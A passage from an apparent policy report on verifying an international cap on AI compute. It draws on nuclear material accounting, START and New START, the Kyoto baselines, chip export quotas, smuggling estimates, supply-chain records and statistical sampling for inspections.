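| Age of the figure | g = 1.2 | g = 3.17 | g = 4.5 |
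|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 3 months | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 6 months | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.12 |
| 9 months | 1.15 | 2.37 | 3.09 |
| 12 months | 1.20 | 3.17 | 4.50 |

The official's choice between the two fast rates hardly matters if the gap is a month, but over nine months it changes the answer by 30 per cent.

Steady growth is a fair approximation for a very large fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 3.7 times as many, 4.98 million, a year later. If chips start running three months after they are sold, the formula implies that 72 per cent of the stock was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's model, which allows for a range of delays, gives 69 per cent.

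The approximation is less accurate for a developer with a few big sites, because data centres open in large phases. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e in both October 2025 and January 2026, and 832,000 by April. SpaceXAI's compute roughly tripled over 2025, and scaling the October figure forward at that rate gives about 740,000 for January, a third above the estimate.

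A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the developer kept growing, which is what a verifier is trying to find out. A developer that stopped buying chips in June to stay within the cap would appear to have broken it by December. Growth scaling can help an official decide which declarations to query first, but it can't show that a developer is over the cap.

### Rolling an inventory forward

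The official can get a much better answer from a dated list of chips. They start from the list, add every chip delivered after its date and subtract every chip that has left since then.

Alder had 350,000 H100s and 350,000 GB200s on 30 June, or 1.24 million H100e. Suppose its receipts show that the 200,000 chips it was expecting were all GB200s and arrived by 31 December, adding 506,000 H100e, and that it scrapped 20,000 H100s. Its year-end total is then 1.72 million H100e, excluding any chips it rents. Multiplying the June figure by 1.78 would have given 2.2 million, nearly half a million too many.

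Retirements hardly affect the total while a fleet is growing this fast. In a stock that grows by a factor of 3.17 every year, chips more than five years old make up about 0.3 per cent, even if none are retired.

Reported chip failures will matter much more once a cap takes effect. A developer at its limit can add a chip only by removing one, so it gains by falsely reporting that chips have failed. Real failures are common enough to make such reports plausible. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. That is about nine faults a year for every hundred chips, though many of those chips presumably worked again after a restart or a repair. A developer with a million H100e could report 5 per cent of them dead each year, keep them running and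 gain room for another 50,000 H100e annually.

The MIRI draft's strict rule that broken chips count until they are certified destroyed therefore seems right for a cap, even if it means storing some scrap for a while. An accounting write-off shouldn't count as a retirement either. Companies often spread the cost of a chip over about six years, but a chip with no remaining book value can still train a model.

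### Dated exchanges under START I and New START

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear forces, came with a memorandum listing both sides' missiles, bombers and warheads as of 1 September 1990. The common date made the two lists comparable, but they were eleven months old when the presidents signed the treaty. When it took effect in December 1994, the lists were more than four years old and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty required fresh data within 30 days of taking effect, and inspectors had about four months to check those figures at the sites.

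New START had a similar routine. The United States and Russia exchanged full data every six months, as of 1 March and 1 September, and notified each other of most changes within five days. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. Each side could use the notifications to keep a running inventory of the other's forces, then use the next full exchange to find any changes it had missed.

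Data exchanged every six months were good enough for nuclear arms control because nuclear forces change slowly. The number of deployed American warheads fell from 1,800 in February 2011 to 1,420 in September 2022, or about 2 per cent a year, so comparing figures dated six months apart produced an error of roughly 1 per cent. The same gap in OpenAI's power figures for 2025 would produce an error of 78 per cent.

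Even with the 90-day register updates in the MIRI draft, the true total for a developer growing as fast as OpenAI did could be a third above the registered total when the next update was due. Notifications within five days would keep that gap below 2 per cent on average and shouldn't be too much work, since developers at this scale tend to receive chips in big batches.

### Why a baseline rewards a high declaration

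START I set absolute limits. Under its counting rules, the Soviet Union declared 10,271 warheads and the United States 10,563, and each had to come down to 6,000. Declaring a few hundred more would not have allowed either country to keep more.

A cap relative to each party's opening stock instead gives parties a reason to declare as much as possible at the start. If a treaty let every developer hold up to 120 per cent of what it declared on the base date, each chip declared would raise that developer's limit by 1.2 chips for as long as the treaty lasted. A company in Nscale's position could claim room for 60,000 accelerators by counting its active chips, or 553,000 by counting its contracted ones as well. It would also want to include broken chips and any it could borrow for the base date.

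A developer would benefit especially from declaring chips that don't exist. If it declared 100,000 imaginary accelerators, it could later buy 100,000 real ones without reporting them, and its declared total would still match what inspectors found. Inspectors enforcing an absolute cap mostly look for undeclared chips, but under a relative cap they would also have to check that every declared chip exists before the limits took effect.

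If the base date were in the future, developers would rush to buy chips before it, even if every declaration were honest. A base date in the past prevents this, and it lets verifiers use sales records from before anybody had a reason to inflate them. But any developer that has grown quickly since then will ask for a later date.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how such requests can raise a country's limit. For 2008 to 2012, it limited rich and formerly communist countries' greenhouse gas emissions to a percentage of their 1990 emissions. Countries could no longer change what they had emitted in 1990, but they could argue for a different year. Five formerly communist countries used earlier ones: Slovenia chose 1986, Bulgaria and Poland 1988, Romania 1989, and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987. Their emissions had been higher before their economies collapsed, so the earlier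 years gave them larger allowances.

Any country with a limit could also use 1995 as its base year for certain fluorinated gases. Countries where land use and forestry had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could add emissions from clearing land to their baseline, which mainly helped Australia. Russia and Ukraine kept 1990 as their base year and still benefited. Their limits were 100 per cent of 1990 emissions, and by 2008 they were emitting far less, so they had a large surplus of allowances they could sell.

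A compute treaty could copy one safeguard from Kyoto. Expert teams reviewed each country's base-year figures, and Kyoto's administrators then fixed that country's allowance in tonnes. If negotiators insist on a relative cap, they could verify each baseline once, convert it into a fixed number of H100e and refuse to reopen it. A single absolute cap would still be simpler, but it would be harder to persuade the countries that already have the most chips to accept it.

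### The American quota on chips for China

The January 2026 export rule, which eased the sale of chips like the H200 to China, sets a limit that moves with an exporter's US shipments. According to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must certify that their total shipments of a product to China and Macau will be "no more than 50%" of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. They must also report how many units they have shipped to American commercial customers when they apply for a licence. An exporter that sells two more chips at home can therefore apply to send one more to China.

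These provisions end the American count on the day of the application but set no start date. The natural reading is that the count covers everything shipped since the product's launch. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses that reading. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85 per cent of them to American customers, which allows 850,000 for China. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the quota to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

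*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from IAPS, another think tank, gives the same 890,000 but describes the base as American sales "last year". If regulators adopted that reading, the quota would be much smaller, because American buyers had largely switched to newer chips by 2025. For example, if only 400,000 of the 1.7 million American H200s had shipped that year, China could buy 200,000.

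CNAS's estimate also mixes dates. Its 85 per cent comes from an Epoch AI survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, which put 74.4 per cent of the world's compute in the United States and 11.5 per cent in other countries outside China. CNAS applied that share, which covers every kind of chip, to sales of one product up to the end of that year. If the true share was 75 per cent, the H200 quota would be 750,000.

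Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, gave a much higher estimate of about two million chips in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*. He may have been counting more products than CNAS did. CNAS expects licences only for the H200 and the MI325X, because those are the two chips on which the government collects a 25 per cent tariff. If the government licensed every chip that the rule newly allows, including the H100, CNAS's estimate would rise to 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

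The number of chips that China has received depends on the stage at which one counts them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the H200's generation for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and has since stopped shipping them. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s at the price of about $27,000 that Reuters reported. But around 600,000 were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. American export controls have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so those chips would seem to use up about 70 per cent of CNAS's estimated H200 quota, even though none had reached a data centre on the mainland.

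## Reconciling declarations with production and transfer records

Alder's year-end total of 1.72 million H100e comes entirely from its own receipts and scrap records. An official can check the total by counting Alder's chips and by asking the companies that made and sold them how many they delivered. Nuclear inspectors have made similar comparisons for decades, and much of their method works for chips.

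### The material balance equation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. The operator of each area records everything that enters or leaves, and periodically takes stock of what is inside. Inspectors then compare the stock found with the stock that the records imply:

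inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for", and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the same formula. A positive result means there is less material than there should be, and a negative result means there is more.

How much a gap matters depends on how accurately the operator measured each term. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the standard error of the inventory difference is

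σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²removals + σ²closing)

For bulk material, such as plutonium dissolved in acid or uranium powder, this error never disappears. Some of the material sticks to pipes, some goes out with the waste, and every scale and chemical test is slightly off. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5 per cent of years when nothing has been diverted, a loss must reach 3.3 standard errors, or about 260 kilograms, before they have a 95 per cent chance of noticing it from the annual balance alone. They therefore also use cameras and seals.

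Records of countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, should balance exactly. An operator who starts with 200, receives 50 and ships 30 should have 220. The Department of Energy's definition treats any other result as a sign of a problem that needs investigation, such as an accounting mistake. Finished accelerators are also countable items, so their records should balance exactly too.

### The missing American plutonium

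The American government's plutonium accounts show how large a gap can grow when the material is handled in bulk and the records are old. In 1996 the Department of Energy published a history of all the plutonium it and its predecessors had made or acquired since 1944. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) updated the figures. The table rearranges both balances, in tonnes, to fit the equation.

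| | To 1994 | To 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or received | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Removed | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock that the records imply | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock found | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The missing 2.4 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 300 bombs by the IAEA's measure, but most of it is probably in waste. Workers recovered 0.4 tonnes of the original gap while cleaning out old sites at Rocky Flats, Colorado, and Hanford, Washington. The Department of Energy attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s, when operators measured plutonium in waste poorly. It now estimates that waste holds 9.7 tonnes, 1.9 tonnes more than the records show as discarded, which would account for most of the remaining difference.

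Even this figure is uncertain. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, preliminarily estimated that 12.7 tonnes had been discarded by 2009. If all of that had come out of the accounted stock, the inventory difference would change sign, and the United States would have about 2.5 tonnes more plutonium than its records implied. Either way, the worst-kept records were those of removals, presumably because people measured waste less carefully than plutonium for weapons. Under a compute cap, the worst-kept records could easily be those of scrapped accelerators, since companies have little commercial reason to keep good records of hardware they are throwing away.

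### Twenty thousand missing chips

Suppose a developer opens the year with 1,000,000 accelerators, receives 400,000 and retires 30,000. Its records imply 1,370,000, but a full count finds 1,350,000:

1,000,000 + 400,000 − 30,000 − 1,350,000 = 20,000

If all four numbers are exact counts, 20,000 chips are missing or the records are wrong. A clerk may have entered a delivery twice, or technicians may have scrapped a batch without reporting it. The developer may also have moved the chips to an undeclared site. With serial numbers, an official can list the 20,000 missing units and ask about each one, which is impossible with missing plutonium.

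The case is much weaker if the opening figure was an estimate. For example, inspectors may have sampled a few halls on the first day of the treaty and scaled up the result, with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 10,000 chips. The gap would then be only two standard errors. The table shows how the verdict changes with the quality of the opening figure, assuming the other three numbers are exact and the errors are normally distributed.

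| Standard error of opening figure | In chips | Gap in standard errors | Chance of a gap this large with no missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 16% | 160,000 | 0.1 | 45% |

The last row is about as accurate as Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips from its electrical power. With an opening figure that inaccurate, the balance can't be used to find 20,000 chips.

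With a 2.3 per cent chance of a false alarm on each balance, a treaty body that checked 50 developers every quarter and raised an alarm at two standard errors would wrongly suspect an honest developer four or five times a year. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one every four years, but the body would miss the 20,000 chips. A recount is therefore the sensible response to a gap of two standard errors, and it is quite cheap for chips.

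The phrase "uncertain by 1 per cent" also needs a definition. If it means a 95 per cent margin instead of a standard error, the standard error is about 5,100 chips and the same gap is nearly four standard errors, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

Adding up several periods also helps reveal repeated secret removals. Each closing count becomes the next opening count, so the intermediate counts cancel, leaving only the first count, the last one and the recorded movements between them. An error in the baseline estimate therefore affects the total only once, while continued removals widen the gap each year. If the developer secretly removes 20,000 chips a year and the baseline estimate has a standard error of 10,000, the cumulative gap after four years is 80,000 chips, or eight standard errors.

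An official should run a separate balance for each type of chip and convert to H100e only afterwards. In a single H100e balance, 1,000 missing GB200s, at 2.53 H100e each, would cancel out 2,530 unrecorded H100s, and the balance would show no gap.

The balance can close exactly even when the developer has hidden chips. If the developer buys 50,000 chips, leaves them out of its receipts and keeps them in an undeclared building, they appear in neither the book inventory nor the count. To find them, the official needs records that the developer did not write.

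### From wafer to server

Production and transfer records start at the chip factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones might train a model together.

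A factory etches the circuits for many dies onto a silicon wafer. After testing, a packaging plant joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make a finished accelerator. An assembler puts accelerators into servers, and a carrier delivers the servers to a data centre. A treaty could define each stage as a material balance area, so that removals from one stage become receipts at the next.

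Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates the packaging, while just three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. They expect tracking every new chip from fabrication to a monitored facility to be technically sufficient, with halting production as the last resort. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could be considerable because chip companies guard their production figures closely.

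The first stage is more like accounting for bulk material, because a standard wafer has room for about sixty of the largest dies but an outsider doesn't know how many of them work. For 50,000 wafers, an error of five percentage points in the assumed share of good dies changes the estimate by 150,000 dies, enough for 75,000 B300s. Wafer records are therefore a rough check on output, and exact accounting has to start when dies pass their tests.

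Memory provides a second check at the packaging plant, because each B300 needs two dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose a plant receives 2.1 million good dies and 8.4 million stacks and reports shipping one million B300s. It should have 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks left over, enough for another 50,000 accelerators. If the plant secretly made those accelerators and claimed that the 100,000 dies were faulty, that claim would not explain the 400,000 missing stacks.

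A party hiding 50,000 finished accelerators could get around this check by claiming that they had failed their final test, because a failed accelerator uses the same parts as a hidden one. The implied failure rate, just under 5 per cent, might not look suspicious. Inspectors would need to see the rejects, so the rule that a broken chip counts until its destruction is certified should apply at the packaging plant as well as in the data centre.

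China's own chips are an exception to most of this. For an Nvidia chip, the manufacturer, memory supplier, designer and buyer are usually separate companies, often in different countries. Huawei's chips are made largely within China, so the Chinese government would control most of the evidence. The quantities are still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. A treaty that allowed that share to grow would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

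### Sellers' records against buyers' records

Officials can match sales the same way as leases, except that some goods will be in transit. Suppose an assembler reports shipping 150,000 accelerators to Cedar by 31 December, while Cedar reports receiving 138,000. If 7,000 of the missing 12,000 left the factory in the last week of the year and have signed receipts from January, 5,000 remain unexplained. The IAEA makes the same comparison for nuclear shipments and calls the gap a shipper/receiver difference.

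A developer trying to stay under a cap has a reason to leave out purchases, whereas its supplier usually wants to report every sale to investors. If the two conspire to hide a sale, the supplier will have received chips from the packaging plant that it can't account for. Hiding a chip from the start would take false records at the factory, the packaging plant, the memory maker and the assembler, but after an honest sale, one dishonest buyer could hide it alone.

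Epoch AI has had to do this kind of reconciliation with public figures. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that percentage had stayed the same in 2025, a smaller share of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for Meta to about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the two sets of figures agree by changing one of them. A verifier would want the actual delivery figures from Nvidia and Meta.

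The check is more independent for CoreWeave, which reported having 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and disclosed its power capacity through 2025. Epoch AI used those figures to estimate CoreWeave's fleet and calculated that renting it out should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. The company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

Reconciliation also catches honest mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". It had therefore counted about a million H100e twice and overstated the world total by around 5 per cent. After the correction, the totals for owners matched the totals for sales.

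Another check is to compare the customs records of the exporting and importing countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree, because import values may include freight and countries treat goods in transit differently. Freight can't explain a sixfold gap, but false paperwork could. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If they had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have counted them as servers.

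The nearest thing to a public inventory difference for AI chips concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at its sites equivalent to about 86,000. Since the company was founded only in 2023, its opening stock was zero:

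0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

This assumes that Megaspeed had not legitimately disposed of any GPUs, and the two figures may not cover the same chips on the same date. Some GPUs could have been in a warehouse or on their way to a site. Epoch AI puts the gap at about 111,000 H100e, but its model allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China. A treaty declaration would have resolved much of this uncertainty because it would have included a dated stock list covering warehouses.

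Serial numbers can link a single item to its sale. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server company Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had export permits for the sale and an agreement that barred the buyer from reselling the rack to restricted destinations. Its records identified the buyer, but apparently nobody compared them with the buyer's stock until the rack had turned up in Shanghai.

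The Malaysian government did not have the list it needed for such a check, so its trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers. Matching serial numbers isn't proof, because smugglers have copied them onto other servers before an inspection, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen of CSIS.

### How much of the world's stock has a known owner

The same reconciliation can be attempted worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further research to trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, and use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

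These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, though the paper calls them chips. Google's five million or so H100e are about a quarter of the world's total in Epoch AI's estimates, which puts that total at about 20 million H100e. The 15.7 million can be reconstructed in the same unit. The five biggest owners held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Adding its figures for xAI and CoreWeave gives:

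0.71 × 20.2 million + 0.55 million + 0.85 million ≈ 15.7 million H100e

The difference between the number of chips and their computing power matters to anyone trying to find the hardware. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, which together had the computing power of two million H100s. An item balance needs the number of physical chips of each type, which no published world total reliably provides.

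Much of the unassigned 3.36 million H100e probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies that Epoch AI did not model individually, so unassigned compute is not necessarily missing. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Under a treaty, these companies would file declarations, and the unassigned remainder would shrink quickly.

The proposed limit on a hidden cluster looks less secure, because it is a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors in different estimates partly cancel, but an error of 5 per cent in the total would still equal the whole million. The purely bookkeeping mistake over Oracle's chips was that large.

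A global balance also has to allow for delivery and installation. About 20 million H100e had left the manufacturers by the end of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that about 16 million of them were running if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. An official who compared chips sold with chips running would therefore find 4 to 8 million H100e "missing", most of them still in boxes or unfinished data centers. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at that time that was not yet counted in sales figures.

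### Estimates of smuggled chips

Some of the unassigned chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Its 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the chips first went to smaller buyers, as Epoch AI assumes, they would make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100e without a listed owner.

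Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggled compute. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations (about 282,000 H100e), discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. This gave about 700,000.

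The allegations are weak evidence. Two cases, Megaspeed and one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for about nine-tenths of the total, and neither had been proved in court when Epoch AI published its estimate. The share of smuggling that is detected is even harder to know. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent.

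The table compares this estimate with two others, using the figures in Epoch AI's comparison and 90 per cent intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

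The estimates are not independent, so it is less reassuring that they look close. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its model of the grey market on CNAS's. Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates also differ more in H100e than in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newest.

The Information later reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, which would sharply raise the total from known cases. Reuters could not verify this report, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents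 named explicitly and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Public records confirm that the trade exists but evidently reveal very little of it.

If a treaty required companies to record each chip at every handover, a smuggled chip would leave a shortfall in the stock of the last company that had signed for it. The treaty body could add up these shortfalls to estimate how many chips had been smuggled, without having to guess what share of smuggling is detected. The remaining uncertainty would come mainly from false counts and from chips sold before the records began.

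### South Africa's past production

For those older chips, the best precedent is South Africa. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn. Inspectors could check whether the declaration was correct by weighing and testing the material South Africa showed them. To check whether it was complete, they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country could have made before inspections began.

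They concentrated on the pilot enrichment plant that had produced it. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, but doesn't create any. Natural uranium is about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, so every tonne fed into a plant contains 7.1 kilograms, which must end up in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers (called tails) or the losses. Inspectors can therefore write a balance for uranium-235 over a plant's whole life:

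uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + in the tails + losses

The method is very sensitive to errors in the measured uranium-235 content of the tails. At a plant with 500 tonnes of tails, an error of 0.01 percentage points in their average content amounts to 50 kilograms of uranium-235, twice the quantity that the IAEA treats as significant. The first balances for the South African plant showed apparent discrepancies. Inspectors used years of operating records to reconstruct what the plant had done, including a long interruption after a chemical accident in 1979. An estimate based on the plant's design capacity would have overstated its output.

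In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA then also examined the weapons programme. It concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. This did not prove that nothing was hidden, and it depended on a government that had given up its weapons and opened its records and sites. A government that wanted to keep a secret stock would have cooperated much less.

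A compute treaty body could reconstruct past production in the same way from wafer starts, packaging records and memory deliveries, then compare the total with everything that developers, cloud companies and distributors declared. It would have two advantages over the inspectors in South Africa. For most chips, companies other than the declarant hold the production records, so a developer could not rewrite them alone. The relevant history is also short, because chip production has grown so fast that the latest two years of shipments make up most of the world's computing power, whereas plutonium from the 1950s still works in a bomb. The treaty body could start with those two years and check the older, patchier records later.

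## Inspecting declared sites and searching for undeclared ones

Production and sales records can show how many accelerators Alder has received, but only a visit can show whether they are in the buildings where Alder declared them. Visits to declared sites test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because inspectors don't visit buildings nobody has told them about. Searching for undeclared buildings takes other methods, which are generally less reliable.

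### From the site list to the rack

Scher and Thiergart describe an inspection system that needs no new technology. Each country lists the data centres that hold AI chips, counts the chips in each and keeps an up-to-date register of them. Foreign inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have the register and the counts in place in under a year, given enough political will.

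Alder's year-end list contains 880,000 accelerators: 550,000 GB200s and 330,000 H100s. Suppose Alder keeps them at twelve sites and records a serial number, type and rack position for each one. The inspectors name a site at short notice, and Alder stops moving hardware there. The inspectors first count the racks, which is quick because 100,000 GB200s fill only about 1,400 racks of 72. A random number generator then picks entries from the list, and the inspectors go to each position, read the serial number and check the chip type.

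An electronic check is stronger evidence than a label, which smugglers can copy. Some chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number the chip can use to sign messages. An inspector can send the chip a new random number and check the signature it returns. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well existing chips protect their keys against a capable government, so for now inspectors would want to see the chip as well as its signature.

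Picking entries from the list catches only chips that Alder listed and doesn't have. Under a cap, Alder would gain more from having chips it didn't list. Inspectors therefore also need to work in the other direction, picking random positions on the floor plan and checking that whatever is there appears on the list. Financial auditors test a company's stock in both directions for the same reason.

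### How many chips to check

If a fraction f of the entries is false, a randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, and n independent choices are all true with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and the number of checks needed for a given chance is

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a 95 per cent chance of catching a list that is 1 per cent false, n is 299. At 95 per cent, n is roughly 3 ÷ f.

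| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. About 300 are enough for a list of 100,000 chips or ten million. A hall of only 1,000 chips, ten of them false, would need slightly fewer, 258, because the inspectors never check the same chip twice.

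If 300 checks turn up nothing, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the list is false. But 1 per cent of Alder's list is 8,800 chips, or about 22,000 H100e if they are all GB200s. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 checks. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes for each chip, five pairs could do 300 checks in 10 hours and 3,000 in 100 hours.

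A single false entry is weak evidence of cheating. If honest clerks get one entry in 200 wrong, a check of 300 entries has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, so a treaty that demanded a perfect sample would fail most honest developers. The kind of mistake is more informative. A chip in the wrong rack is probably a clerical error, while a working chip that appears nowhere on the list needs an explanation.

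The formula also assumes that every chip in the fleet has an equal chance of selection. Suppose all the false entries are at one of Alder's twelve sites and the inspectors visit three at random. They have a 25 per cent chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check at each one. Four rounds a year, each with a new random choice of three sites, would raise the chance of visiting it at least once to 68 per cent. An unexplained gap in the delivery records could also point them to a particular site. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of facilities, where companies would still own them. A good reason to do so is that inspectors could then visit a larger share of the sites.

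### Seals, cameras and gates

A count only shows what was at a site on the day inspectors made it. To detect changes between visits, nuclear inspectors use cameras, as well as seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

Seals would suit a warehouse of spare chips but would be a nuisance in a working data hall, where technicians have to replace broken parts. At the fault rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a rack of 72 chips would have six or seven faults a year, and some of the repairs would require breaking the seal. Cameras are more practical in a data hall. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras and point them at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or swaps hardware.

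They also propose jointly monitoring the gates where equipment enters and leaves, which they think is feasible in under two years. The precedent is Votkinsk, a missile factory in Russia where American inspectors kept a permanent watch on the exits from 1988 to 2009. Those inspectors only needed to examine vehicles and containers big enough to hold a missile. Accelerators are much smaller, so inspectors at a data centre would have to check far more of the traffic, but they would get their own record of receipts and removals to compare with the developer's.

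### New START's eighteen inspections

The United States and Russia inspected each other's declared nuclear sites for nine years under New START. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which the two governments exchanged and inspectors could check. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) explains that each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for sites with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons (Type Two). Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after reaching the country.

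At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If 5 per cent of Russia's missiles had carried more warheads than declared, ten random choices in a year would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding one. If 20 per cent had, the chance would have been 89 per cent. The real chances were lower because some Type One inspections went to bomber bases instead of missile bases. Chip inspectors could do much better because they can check hundreds of accelerators in one visit.

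START I had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each Type One inspection combined two of the older kinds, and that Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the number at 35 sites, down from 70, and quotes Admiral Mullen's remark that there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. His remark is true only if each combined inspection counts as two, since actual visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51 a year.

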